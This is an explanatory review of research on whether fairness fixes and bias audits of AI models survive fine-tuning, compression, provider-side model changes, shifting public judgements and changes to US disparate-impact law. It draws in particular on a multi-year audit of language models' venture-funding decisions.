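Companies that use language models rarely train them from scratch. They take a model already trained on a large body of text and adapt it by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or by writing instructions in a prompt. They may also compress the model to run it more cheaply. If the original developer reduced the model's stereotypes, any of these steps could undo that work.

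In 2022, Steed and colleagues examined the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that biases in a pre-trained model carry over to the models people make from it. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) reports that they and several other groups found no correlation between a model's bias before fine-tuning and its bias afterwards. If that holds, a low bias score for the original model is little evidence that a company's fine-tuned version will also have low bias.

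*Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) describes a more direct test, which followed debiased models through fine-tuning. The researchers applied three debiasing methods to the language models BERT and RoBERTa, then measured bias on the new task every 500 training steps, up to 5,500. Bias rose in both the original and the debiased models, and the benefit of debiasing gradually shrank as the models picked up biases from the new training data. In some cases the debiased version was more biased than the original even early on. The study tracked how an intervention's effect decayed relative to the original models, a comparison that few of the studies of lending or medicine provide. However, both models are small and old by current standards.

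Unlike fine-tuning, prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the original biases persist. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), from researchers at Apple, compares language models' biases before and after a prompt sets them a new task. The correlation between the two was at least 0.94 for gender in a task about which person a pronoun refers to. In question answering, it was at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion. None of the several prompts the researchers tried for reducing bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups, so a company can't rely on an instruction to be fair. The correlations also suggest that a correction to the model itself is more likely to survive a new prompt than to survive fine-tuning.

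How much fine-tuning changes fairness seems to depend on how much of the model it alters and where. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) examines fine-tuning methods that use little computing power, applied with harmless data to models already trained to follow instructions. Two methods that add small trainable parts inside the network, LoRA and IA³, tended to preserve or improve fairness. Methods that train a string of artificial input placed before the user's text often reduced it. Fine-tuning on computer code also tended to lower fairness, although code has no obvious connection to social groups.

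*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also removed some of the facts researchers had edited into a model, and that training all the weights removed far more of them than LoRA did. The edits concerned facts rather than stereotypes, so the result is only an analogy for debiasing.

Compressing a model can also erase a fairness correction. Quantization, a common form of compression, stores the model's weights with less precision. Suppose debiasing moved a weight from 0.54 to 0.46. If quantization rounds to the nearest 0.25, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Real methods choose the rounded values to keep the model's output close to the original, but even if the output changes little on average, it can change more for a particular group.

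Tests of quantization give mixed results:

- *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more stereotyping and more unequal treatment of groups after quantization, but less toxic language.
- *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026), which uses 13 bias benchmarks, concludes that quantization can amplify or suppress bias in unexpected ways.

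Two other kinds of compression tend to reduce bias, according to the 2025 study's review of earlier work: removing whole parts of a network, and training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, though the smaller model is less capable. These results show that compression changes how biased a model is, but not whether it removes an earlier fix. Testing that requires comparing a debiased model with an untreated one before and after both are compressed.

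### Building fairness into the update

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) listed how to correct fairness drift as one of the unsolved problems of model maintenance. Researchers have since proposed methods for several kinds of update.

The simplest remedy for the hospital in the worked example is to recalibrate each group separately, which gives 10% for group A and 8% for group B. But the hospital has to estimate those risks from recent patients, and a small group, which most needs the separate correction, has the least data. With 1,000 patients, only 100 are in group B, and the standard error of that group's estimated risk is 2.7 points, more than the 1.8-point error that pooled recalibration causes. With 10,000 patients, the standard error falls to 0.9 points, and separate recalibration becomes the better choice.

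*Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports that group recalibration reduced the demographic parity gap by an average of 2.6 points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 3.5) on credit data that included a simulated recession. Recalibration didn't affect how well the model ranked borrowers.

Siddappa and colleagues repaired their update by changing the alert list. They kept the new scores but reserved for patients without laboratory results the same share of alerts that ordinary retraining would have given them, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. At the second hospital, where they had recorded their prediction in advance, the share of untested admitted patients on the list came within 3 points of its level under ordinary retraining. The list still included more admitted patients overall than it did under ordinary retraining. The repair worked better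 than the alternatives that tried to preserve the old ranking of untested patients.

In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) change what fine-tuning minimises. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which lets a large group outweigh a small one, as in the hospital example. Their method adapts distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the error under the least favourable mix of data within a chosen range. They report significantly less bias in BERT models across several demographic groups. Two other methods reduce bias during compression, so an owner need not debias the model first and hope that the effect survives. *Fair-GPTQ* (2025) adds a penalty for bias to the rule that chooses the rounded weights, and *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) uses paired texts about demographic groups to decide which weights to remove.

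Another approach is to freeze the part of the model that contains the fix. In *PEFTDebias* (2023), a small add-on learns to reduce bias and then stays fixed while the rest of a language model trains on a new task. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) reports tests of a related method. Its first stage is trained to turn each person's data into an internal description, with a penalty for any statistical dependence between that description and the protected attribute. The researchers then froze this stage, discarded the classifier built on it and trained a new one for accuracy alone. On tabular and text data, the gap in true positive rates changed by at most 0.51 points, averaged over 20 runs.

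This fairness intervention survived retraining, but the setting was favourable. The new classifier could use only what the first stage passed on, and the population hadn't changed. An owner who retrained the whole model would lose that protection.

An auditor could also specify in advance which updates are acceptable. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a scheme in which the owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it might switch to. The auditor estimates the current gap in demographic parity and identifies the models in that class with about the same gap. The owner could then switch to any of those without a new audit. If the class is finite, the auditor can in principle find all of them from a large enough sample, but for some infinite classes no sample is large enough. The guarantee also covers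 only changes to the model. If the applicants change as well, an approved model can have a different gap from the one the auditor measured.

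## When the provider changes the model

An organisation that retrains its own model knows when the model changes, but many organisations rent a language model that runs on a provider's computers. Their software sends each request with the name of a model, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and the provider decides which model that name refers to and how to run it. The organisation's system can therefore change even if nobody there has touched it. As with retraining, a fairness fix that suited the old model may not suit the new one.

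### What a model's name refers to

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering the default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces the model behind the name, redirects requests to another model or retires the model.

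Some model names are aliases that refer to whichever recent model the provider chooses. According to Google's changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest switched to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A pinned version, which often has a date in its name, is supposed to stay the same.

A provider can also redirect a name that seems to refer to one specific model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and since 8 October it has answered requests for that model with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices, records that since 1 December requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have also gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a different product line. Google gave 29 days' notice of that redirect. In September it had written that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until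 further notice.

Version drift leaves fewer traces. According to its documentation, OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter the output of the same model. Anthropic brought back its model Fable 5 in July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made Claude's answers worse in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

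### How often the models change

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about the level of chance, while GPT-3.5 got much better at this. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys. *ChatLog* (2023) followed ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps. On one reading test, the score fell from 58% in March to 48% in April.

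These studies mostly measured ability, not fairness, and the two GPT-4 versions were openly different releases. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints, each one model served by one provider. The researchers sent every endpoint the letter "x" once an hour and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its possible first words. In more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but many organisations rent from a hosting company. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

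They found no changes on OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. That is some reassurance for anyone who uses a pinned OpenAI model, but they observed those endpoints for only 6.9 years in total. If the true rate were 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The method also ignored small shifts, and a GPT-4o model that Microsoft served through its Azure cloud did change once in the second half of 2025.

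In the 2026 study, the researchers used a different test on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer model twice that size.

Such tests show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they have become less fair. To find that out, someone has to ask the model the same fairness questions again, and few researchers have done so. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), which used a fixed set of questions across models and dates, notes that most evaluations that track models over time cover only a short period.

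### The same audit a year later

Facchini's study is the most direct test so far. Each model received a prompt to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short start-up pitch and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch, for a language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The names suggested a gender and one of six origins. The universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the less prestigious universities of Utah and Sussex and Harbin Institute of Technology.

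Each model judged 216 different founders 25 times each, for 5,400 calls per run. Facchini ran four models in September 2025, six in September 2026, and six again five weeks later with five extra pitches. The three waves totaled 248,400 calls.

After a year, only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (pinned to its version of 14 April 2025), was still available under the same name and through the same service. The table shows its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The effects of names are relative to White American names, and the effects of a university's country are relative to the United States.

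| Effect on the amount | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| University in China | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
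| University in Britain | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of an elite degree fell from roughly €17,000 to €13,000, and the advantage of a French name disappeared. The prompts were identical, so their wording can't explain these changes.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. If each call counts, the falls in the elite and French advantages are both statistically significant after correction for testing nine effects. But the 5,400 calls use only 36 names, and an auditor wants to know about founders in general. When Facchini treated each name as a single observation, none of the nine changes was significant after correction, and the corrected p-value for the fall in the elite advantage was 0.585.

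A joint test found that the nine changes taken together were larger than chance would produce (p = 0.005). This supports the claim that the overall pattern changed, but does not show which effect did. It may also slightly overstate the evidence. Facchini tested the single effects with a bootstrap suited to small numbers of names, but the joint test relies on a standard formula that can find a difference too easily when there are so few. All five origin effects also fell together, but they are all measured against the same six White American names, so a single shift in how the model treated those names could account for much of the pattern.

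We also can't tell from the answers what OpenAI did. It might have changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered, so even identifying the original model depends on the code that sent the requests.

### Drift or noise

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two runs will differ even if nothing has changed. The October repeat shows roughly how much. GPT-4.1's elite advantage moved by only 0.01 in five weeks, compared with 0.10 over the year, and none of the model's nine effects changed detectably in those five weeks. The effect of a French name changed about four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. The effects of female founders and of Latinx and Kurdish names changed by similar amounts over both periods, so those changes could be noise.

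Facchini calculates that the yearly change in the elite advantage was ten times the five-week change, but a single repeat is a weak basis for estimating noise. With 5,400 calls per run, sampling error alone would make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03 on average. The yearly change is about three times that difference.

Other models were less steady. Facchini repeated the audit on five models whose names had stayed the same:

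- GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no change that survived correction.
- Claude Fable 5.1's elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that did survive, even with names as the unit (p = 0.009).
- GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but that change was not significant at the level of names.

The two models were probably unsteady for different reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage had already moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of its September run, so the model may be erratic. During Claude's October run, the last 20 rounds of calls went about ten times as fast as the first five, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic changed how it was serving the model. Claude shifted more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year, so an audit's age is a poor measure of how far off it is.

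*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) also found that noise depends on the model. When the researchers repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart, Claude models gave the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time. A GPT model gave the same answer only 85.6% of the time, even though the prompts were repeated within days. The researchers also found that a model's behaviour had changed while its name stayed the same, and they could not identify the cause either.

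### What the replacements did

When a provider retires a model, customers usually move to its successor, which nobody has audited in their systems. Facchini compared each original model with the one its provider offered a year later.

| Provider | Elite effect (d), original | Elite effect (d), successor | Elite gap in euros, original | Elite gap in euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
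| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

All four successor models still showed the elite advantage, and all four differed from the originals when Facchini tested the nine effects together. Only DeepSeek's change in the size of the elite advantage in euros remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons.

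The two measures often disagree. Between OpenAI's models, d hardly changed while the gap in euros nearly doubled. Between Mistral's models, d more than doubled even though the gap in euros shrank slightly, because the newer model's amounts varied much less. An auditor could therefore report that Mistral's bias had grown or that it had fallen slightly, depending on the measure.

DeepSeek's successor also changed where founders with elite degrees had an advantage, from mainly the amount they received to mainly their chance of being funded. Among funded founders, the original gave those with elite degrees about €30,000 more than the rest, and the successor gave them only about €9,000 more. The original funded 62.3% of elite founders and 55.5% of the rest, an impact ratio of 0.89, while the successor funded 90.7% and 57.2%, a ratio of 0.63. Half the founders had elite degrees, so these rates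 can be calculated from the published figures. An audit of the amounts alone would have shown a large improvement, even though the impact ratio fell below the usual 0.8 warning level.

Only the OpenAI models were run on the same day. In the other three pairs, a year separates the two runs, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new model with any other changes during that year. A degree from an elite university is not a protected attribute, and an investor might have sound reasons to value one. Nobody applied a fairness fix to the models in the experiment, so the study is evidence that an audit result can go out of date, but only indirect evidence that fixes stop working over time.

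### How much warning customers get

Facchini also examined 43 passages from the public documentation, policies and contracts of five providers and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models. The table shows how much notice each promised before retiring a generally available model and what happened to a model in the study.

| Company | Notice promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
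| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: still available |
| Together AI | 2–3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek V3.1: removed in May 2026 |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months' notice |

In both cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the notice was half as long as promised. OpenAI's own list of retirements is more mixed. On 14 October 2026, the company announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, three months later. It also gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, but the full six months for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, although Facchini found no reason given for GPT-4.1.

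Redirects can come with less warning than retirements. In Google's changelog, the redirect from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash first appears on the day it took effect.

The companies can also easily withdraw these promises, which appear in documentation they can edit. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same or that the company will announce changes to it. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that a pinned model won't change, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings, which are the causes of version drift. Facchini coded the passages alone, with help from a language model, so the coding can't be compared with a second reader's. Large customers may also negotiate terms that differ from the public documents.

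### How misleading is an expired audit?

Facchini explains the results with a theory of evidence anchoring. In this theory, whether an audit stays useful depends on two things. The first is whether the bias belongs to one model, like a bug, or to a whole class of models that learned from similar data. The second is whether changes to the model are controlled by the organisation that has to answer for the decisions or by an outside provider. An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can keep an audit valid by not changing the model. If the bias belongs to the class and a provider controls the model, the theory predicts that the bias will persist even as the evidence about it goes out of date.

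Facchini tested only this last combination, and developed the theory after collecting the first two waves of data. The elite advantage fits the theory well. The advantage was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Across six models with six different pitches each, it was significant in 33 of 36 pairings, and the three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

However, the test was easier to pass than it looks. Facchini chose the elite advantage partly because testing the theory required a bias that was large and present in every model. Its persistence is therefore weak evidence that biases in general persist. In the same data, the advantage of a French name disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year.

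If a bias belongs to the whole class of models, an expired audit still correctly shows its direction. Anyone who read the 2025 results would correctly expect the 2026 models to favour elite founders, but would be wrong about the size of the bias and, for DeepSeek, about which decision to check for it. Those errors are large enough to matter wherever a rule sets a numerical limit.

Recent models do seem to have race and gender biases that run in the same direction. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that they favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The effects appeared in every model family. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which covers six models released over about six months, all 22 gender biases detected favoured women.

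Over a longer period, the direction of bias can also change. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, invited applicants with white-sounding names to a phone screen 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the only model to significantly favour men.

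Gao and colleagues suspect that providers changed the training that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text. But the panel has only one model from 2023, so the reversal depends heavily on that model. The gap also varied within a generation. Among Meta's Llama models from 2024, the smaller one favoured Black-sounding names by 3.01 points and the larger one by 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

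Newer models don't steadily improve, either. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared characters invented by five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Some biases shrank in one version and returned in a later one, notably in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. A "class" of models that shares a bias may therefore cover only a generation or so, and an auditor can't predict whether the next generation will break the pattern.

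The theory also holds that neither the organisation nor a regulator can tell from a model's response that the evidence is out of date. That may be true of a single response, but the tracking studies detected changes by comparing many responses, so an organisation that keeps checking could detect them too.

An organisation that doesn't recheck its fix when the model changes can end up creating a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose an employer used GPT-3.5 Turbo and closed a gap in callback rates by raising the rate for Black applicants by 2.12 points. If it then moved to GPT-4o mini, which favours Black-sounding names by 0.61 points, and kept the adjustment, the gap would be about 2.7 points in the other direction. The original audit would still support the adjustment because it tested the old model.

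## How judgements of what is fair change

An employer that repeats its audit whenever the provider changes the model will notice if a gap has grown or reversed, but the audit won't show whether people still accept the standard of fairness it applies.

"Judgements of fairness change" can mean three separate things, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

- Different people judge the same system differently, and so do people who read different descriptions of it. Many experiments support this.
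- One person comes to judge the same system differently. The evidence is thin, especially over months or years.
- An authority replaces the official test. Published rules document this well.

Disagreement between people can look like change over time. If a bank surveys one set of customers when it introduces a fix and another set two years later, or words the question differently, fairness ratings can fall even though nobody has changed their mind.

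### The same decision, judged differently

Perceived fairness is how fair people judge a system to be, rather than any gap an auditor measures. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) tested whether perceived fairness depends on who or what seems to make the decision. They recruited 179 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Everyone saw the same ten loan applicants, five men and five women, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the others that a statistical model had.

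Eight of the ten applicants had repaid, but the predictor wrongly forecast that four of them would default. In the unbiased version, those four were two men and two women. In the biased version, they were all women, so the predictor was wrong about every woman who had repaid and right about every man.

Participants rated the model 0.33 standard deviations less fair than the analyst, although the two made identical predictions. They were also 0.53 standard deviations less willing to see a bank use it. The biased analyst got about the same ratings as the unbiased model, and two people who had seen the biased analyst made a point of calling that analyst fair.

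Bias seemed to make the difference larger. After a first biased error, the model's fairness rating fell 0.43 standard deviations further than the analyst's. After a first unbiased error, the two did not differ significantly. However, each of the four versions had only about 45 participants, so the contrast between biased and unbiased errors could be partly due to chance.

In practice, organisations are more likely to add a person to an automated process than to replace the process with a person. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied the effect of adding a person, using a system that Amsterdam had proposed for finding illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then had 223 people online each read one of eight versions of the process. In half of the versions, software alone decided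 who would get a warning letter, and in the other half it flagged a property and a civil servant decided. The versions also differed in whether the software applied fixed rules or estimated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

Participants rated the process about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale when a civil servant decided than when software decided alone. This result was exploratory, because the researchers had planned to test what people thought of the decision-maker and then how those opinions related to fairness. Higher fairness ratings went with a belief that the civil servant and software together were more competent and had more integrity than the software alone. Participants didn't see either arrangement as benevolent, with the average rating below the midpoint even when a civil servant decided.

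Earlier experiments had found no such benefit from human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suspect the results differed because the person in those experiments mostly supervised the software, while the civil servant in their study made the decision. They also found that people who agreed with the city's rental policy tended to rate the process as fairer, though the link was weak. Support for a policy can change for reasons unrelated to the software that enforces it.

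The wider literature doesn't show a general preference for human decisions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations. The 14 studies that compared human and algorithmic decisions had conflicting results. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected a computer to decide more fairly, and 33% expected a human to. Students also rated an algorithm as fairer for university admissions. In several studies of hiring and criminal justice, people preferred human decisions, mainly because they thought an algorithm would ignore context. Other studies found no difference. The label "algorithm" seems to hurt perceived fairness in some settings and help it in others.

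People also favour different measures of fairness for different decisions, as the studies in the review show.

| Decision | What respondents judged fairest |
|---|---|
| Predicting crime or skin cancer | Demographic parity |
| Criminal justice | Equal false positive rates, in preference to equal accuracy |
| Dividing loan money between applicants | Shares in proportion to their repayment rates |
| Assigning coursework topics to students | No agreement |

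Some of this variety may come from differences in the questions used. Seven of the studies used a single question, such as how fair the decision was, while 16 adapted longer questionnaires about human decisions. Starke and colleagues found no validated scale for algorithms. At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States, so they provide little evidence about the rest of the world.

Explaining what a fix achieves can change whether people consider it fair. In one of the reviewed studies, respondents disliked the use of race and gender to estimate a defendant's risk before trial. Their support rose substantially once they heard that including this information could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Group-specific cut-offs use the same kind of information, so a lender that discloses its cut-offs without saying what they achieve may be judged less fair than one that explains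 them, even if both make the same decisions.

### Does one person's judgement change?

To show that a person's judgement has changed, a researcher has to ask them the same question at least twice. If the answers differ, the person may have learned something new about the system or may now apply a different standard. They may also be inconsistent, so the researcher needs to repeat the question after a short interval to see how much their answers vary without such a change.

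Mok and colleagues did record changes within the same people, because participants rated each of the ten predictions in turn. The analyst and the model got similar ratings before the first error. Both ratings dropped most sharply after that error, and from then on the model's fairness rating was about a third of a standard deviation below the analyst's. But the whole task took about ten minutes, and participants could have applied the same standard throughout, lowering their ratings because they had just learned that the predictor made mistakes.

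Longer dealings with a system might have other effects. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2022), 809 people played a game in which they applied for business loans. The computer put each player in a red or a blue group and gave them a credit score. They could apply up to ten times and stop any time after the first. Each application cost 50 coins, and an approval paid 100. After every round, players saw how the bank's AI had treated both groups.

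A player with approval probability p gained 100p − 50 coins per application on average, and the coins were worth real money at the end. The table gives the approval rates, with the average gain or loss in brackets.

| | High credit score | Low credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Fair bank, both groups | 70% (+20) | 30% (−20) |
| Biased bank, red group | 90% (+40) | 40% (−10) |
| Biased bank, blue group | 50% (0) | 20% (−30) |

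On average, players rated the biased bank about as fair as the fair one and stayed with it about as long. But the blue group, which the bias hurt, rated the biased bank 0.68 points lower on a scale from 6 to 30 and stayed for 0.69 fewer rounds than players at the fair bank. Both differences are small but statistically significant.

The blue players might have left because the bank treated them worse than others or because they were losing money. To separate these explanations, Gemalmaz and Yin ran a second experiment with 636 people. Players' own chances were now fixed at 70% or 30%, depending on credit score, and only the other group's chances varied. Varying them made almost no difference to how long players stayed, so players seem to have decided based on their own prospects.

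Players whose group did worse than the other group rated their bank as significantly fairer than did players whose bank treated both groups equally. Gemalmaz and Yin suggest that these players saw the bank approve many loans overall and mistook its generosity for fairness. If that is right, a lender could improve its fairness ratings by approving more people from the group it already favours.

In real life, people can also try to become better candidates. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) added this to the game by letting players pay 5 coins for a chance to raise their credit score. In three experiments with 368, 713 and 416 people, the bank's bias had no reliable effect on how often players applied or tried to improve.

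The bank's bias did affect what disadvantaged players thought of it. In the first experiment, they rated it 1.4 points lower, on a scale with a maximum of 30, than players at a fair bank did. In the second, the drop was 2.1 points when people with low scores found it hard to improve. When they found it easy, the drop was 0.6 points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The uncertainty ranges of those two estimates overlap, so the evidence that ease of improvement matters is only suggestive. In the third experiment, players were grouped by their own gender, and the bank favoured men over women. Women rated the biased bank 1.4 points lower but kept applying, while men didn't rate it lower.

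A system's owner can't treat continued use as a sign that people accept the system. The players who thought the bank unfair mostly stayed because they still stood to gain from applying, and a real borrower with few other lenders would have even less choice.

These experiments provide much less evidence about whether judgements change, because the players dealt with the bank repeatedly but rated its fairness only once, at the end. Gemalmaz and Yin point out that participants in an earlier experiment by other researchers, who each got only one decision, did rate an unbiased system as fairer. Repetition may have shifted the players' attention from equality between groups to their own gains. But the earlier experiment had different participants and a different design, and membership of a red or blue group may matter less to people than their race or gender.

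To learn whether customers who accept a lender's fix today will still accept it in three years, researchers would need a panel survey in which the same people judge the same cases year after year. An experiment lasting one sitting can't show this. Starke and colleagues sorted the findings of their 39 studies by features of the algorithm, features of the person, comparisons with human decisions, and consequences, but not by change over time. It is plausible that people change their standards of algorithmic fairness, but these studies provide little evidence that they do, or of how fast.

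### When the legal test changes

Official standards are easier to follow because governments publish them. In American law, a policy has a disparate impact if it disproportionately harms one group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Supreme Court accepted this as a form of employment discrimination in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give a low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. In 2026, several agencies went further and dropped the test:

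- In June, the Transportation Department said it was rescinding part of its long-standing civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
- In July, the Education Department announced that it would no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that the department had applied the old standard most notably to school discipline, where Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.
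- By August, the Federal Trade Commission had followed, as Appel (2026) reported. It said it would stop bringing discrimination cases that rest on disparate impact.
- By October, the Department of Health and Human Services had issued a final rule that ended its use of disparate impact to determine discrimination, which KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

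Suppose a school district uses software to choose pupils for disciplinary review, and the software selects 12% of Black pupils and 6% of white pupils every year. The Education Department could treat that gap as possible discrimination without evidence of intent under the old rule, but not under the new one. The department would therefore no longer consider the gap by itself a violation, even though the software, the pupils and the gap haven't changed.

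Standards can also tighten. Under Meta's settlement over housing advertisements, the target for sex rose so much that the company's passing result from early 2023 would have failed by mid-2024.

Some unintended disparities remain illegal despite the federal retreat. Workers can still bring their own claims under the 1991 law, because an agency can't repeal a statute. Schools and hospitals, however, come under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce the disparate-impact rules under Title VI. When a federal agency drops those rules, the people affected lose their main way of challenging unintended disparities.

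The four-fifths rule, the usual warning level for an impact ratio, may lose its official backing. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines, which contain the rule. If they are withdrawn, an auditor who flags a ratio of 0.75 could no longer cite a current federal guideline as the reason, even though the employer's ratio would be the same.

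A change in the law can also turn a fairness fix from a legal defence into a liability. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission argued that disparate impact cases, which challenge unequal outcomes, exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. A lender with a lower cut-off for group B treats two people with the same score differently because of their group. If the law penalises unequal outcomes, the lender can at least argue that it needs the lower cut-off to comply. The lender loses that argument if the law penalises only intentional differences in treatment, and the cut-off itself then looks like the offence. Employers already face this problem, because the 1991 law also prohibits different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests. An owner might therefore have to remove a fix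 that still closes the gap as well as it did at first.

These rule changes are strong evidence that the legal standard has changed, but not that the public's idea of fairness has, since a new administration can change an agency's rules without a change in public opinion.

### Is a change of opinion a loss of fairness?

A sceptic would say that none of this makes a system less fair. The lender with the adjusted cut-off still achieves equal opportunity, and neither an opinion poll nor a new regulation changes how it treats applicants. Segregated schools, for example, were unjust even when a majority approved of them. If fairness is a fact about how people are treated, public opinion is at most evidence of what is fair, and a fix still works as long as it meets its target.

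The experiments give some support to the sceptic who doubts that perceived fairness is the real test. If it were, a bank could make its model fairer by telling customers that an analyst had made the predictions. Players in the loan game also tended to judge the bank by how it treated them, and the men who benefited from its bias saw nothing wrong with that bias.

But the sceptic assumes that everyone already knows the right target. The common measures of fairness conflict, so an algorithm's owner has to choose between them, and some owners justify their choice by saying that the people affected agreed to it. Starke and colleagues describe research on algorithms that match food donations with non-profit organisations. The people involved disagreed about whether to aim for equality, equity or efficiency. Suppose the organisations vote for equal shares, and a few years later most of them would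 rather send more food to the poorest districts. The algorithm still divides the food equally, but its owner can no longer justify this by saying that the organisations agree to it.

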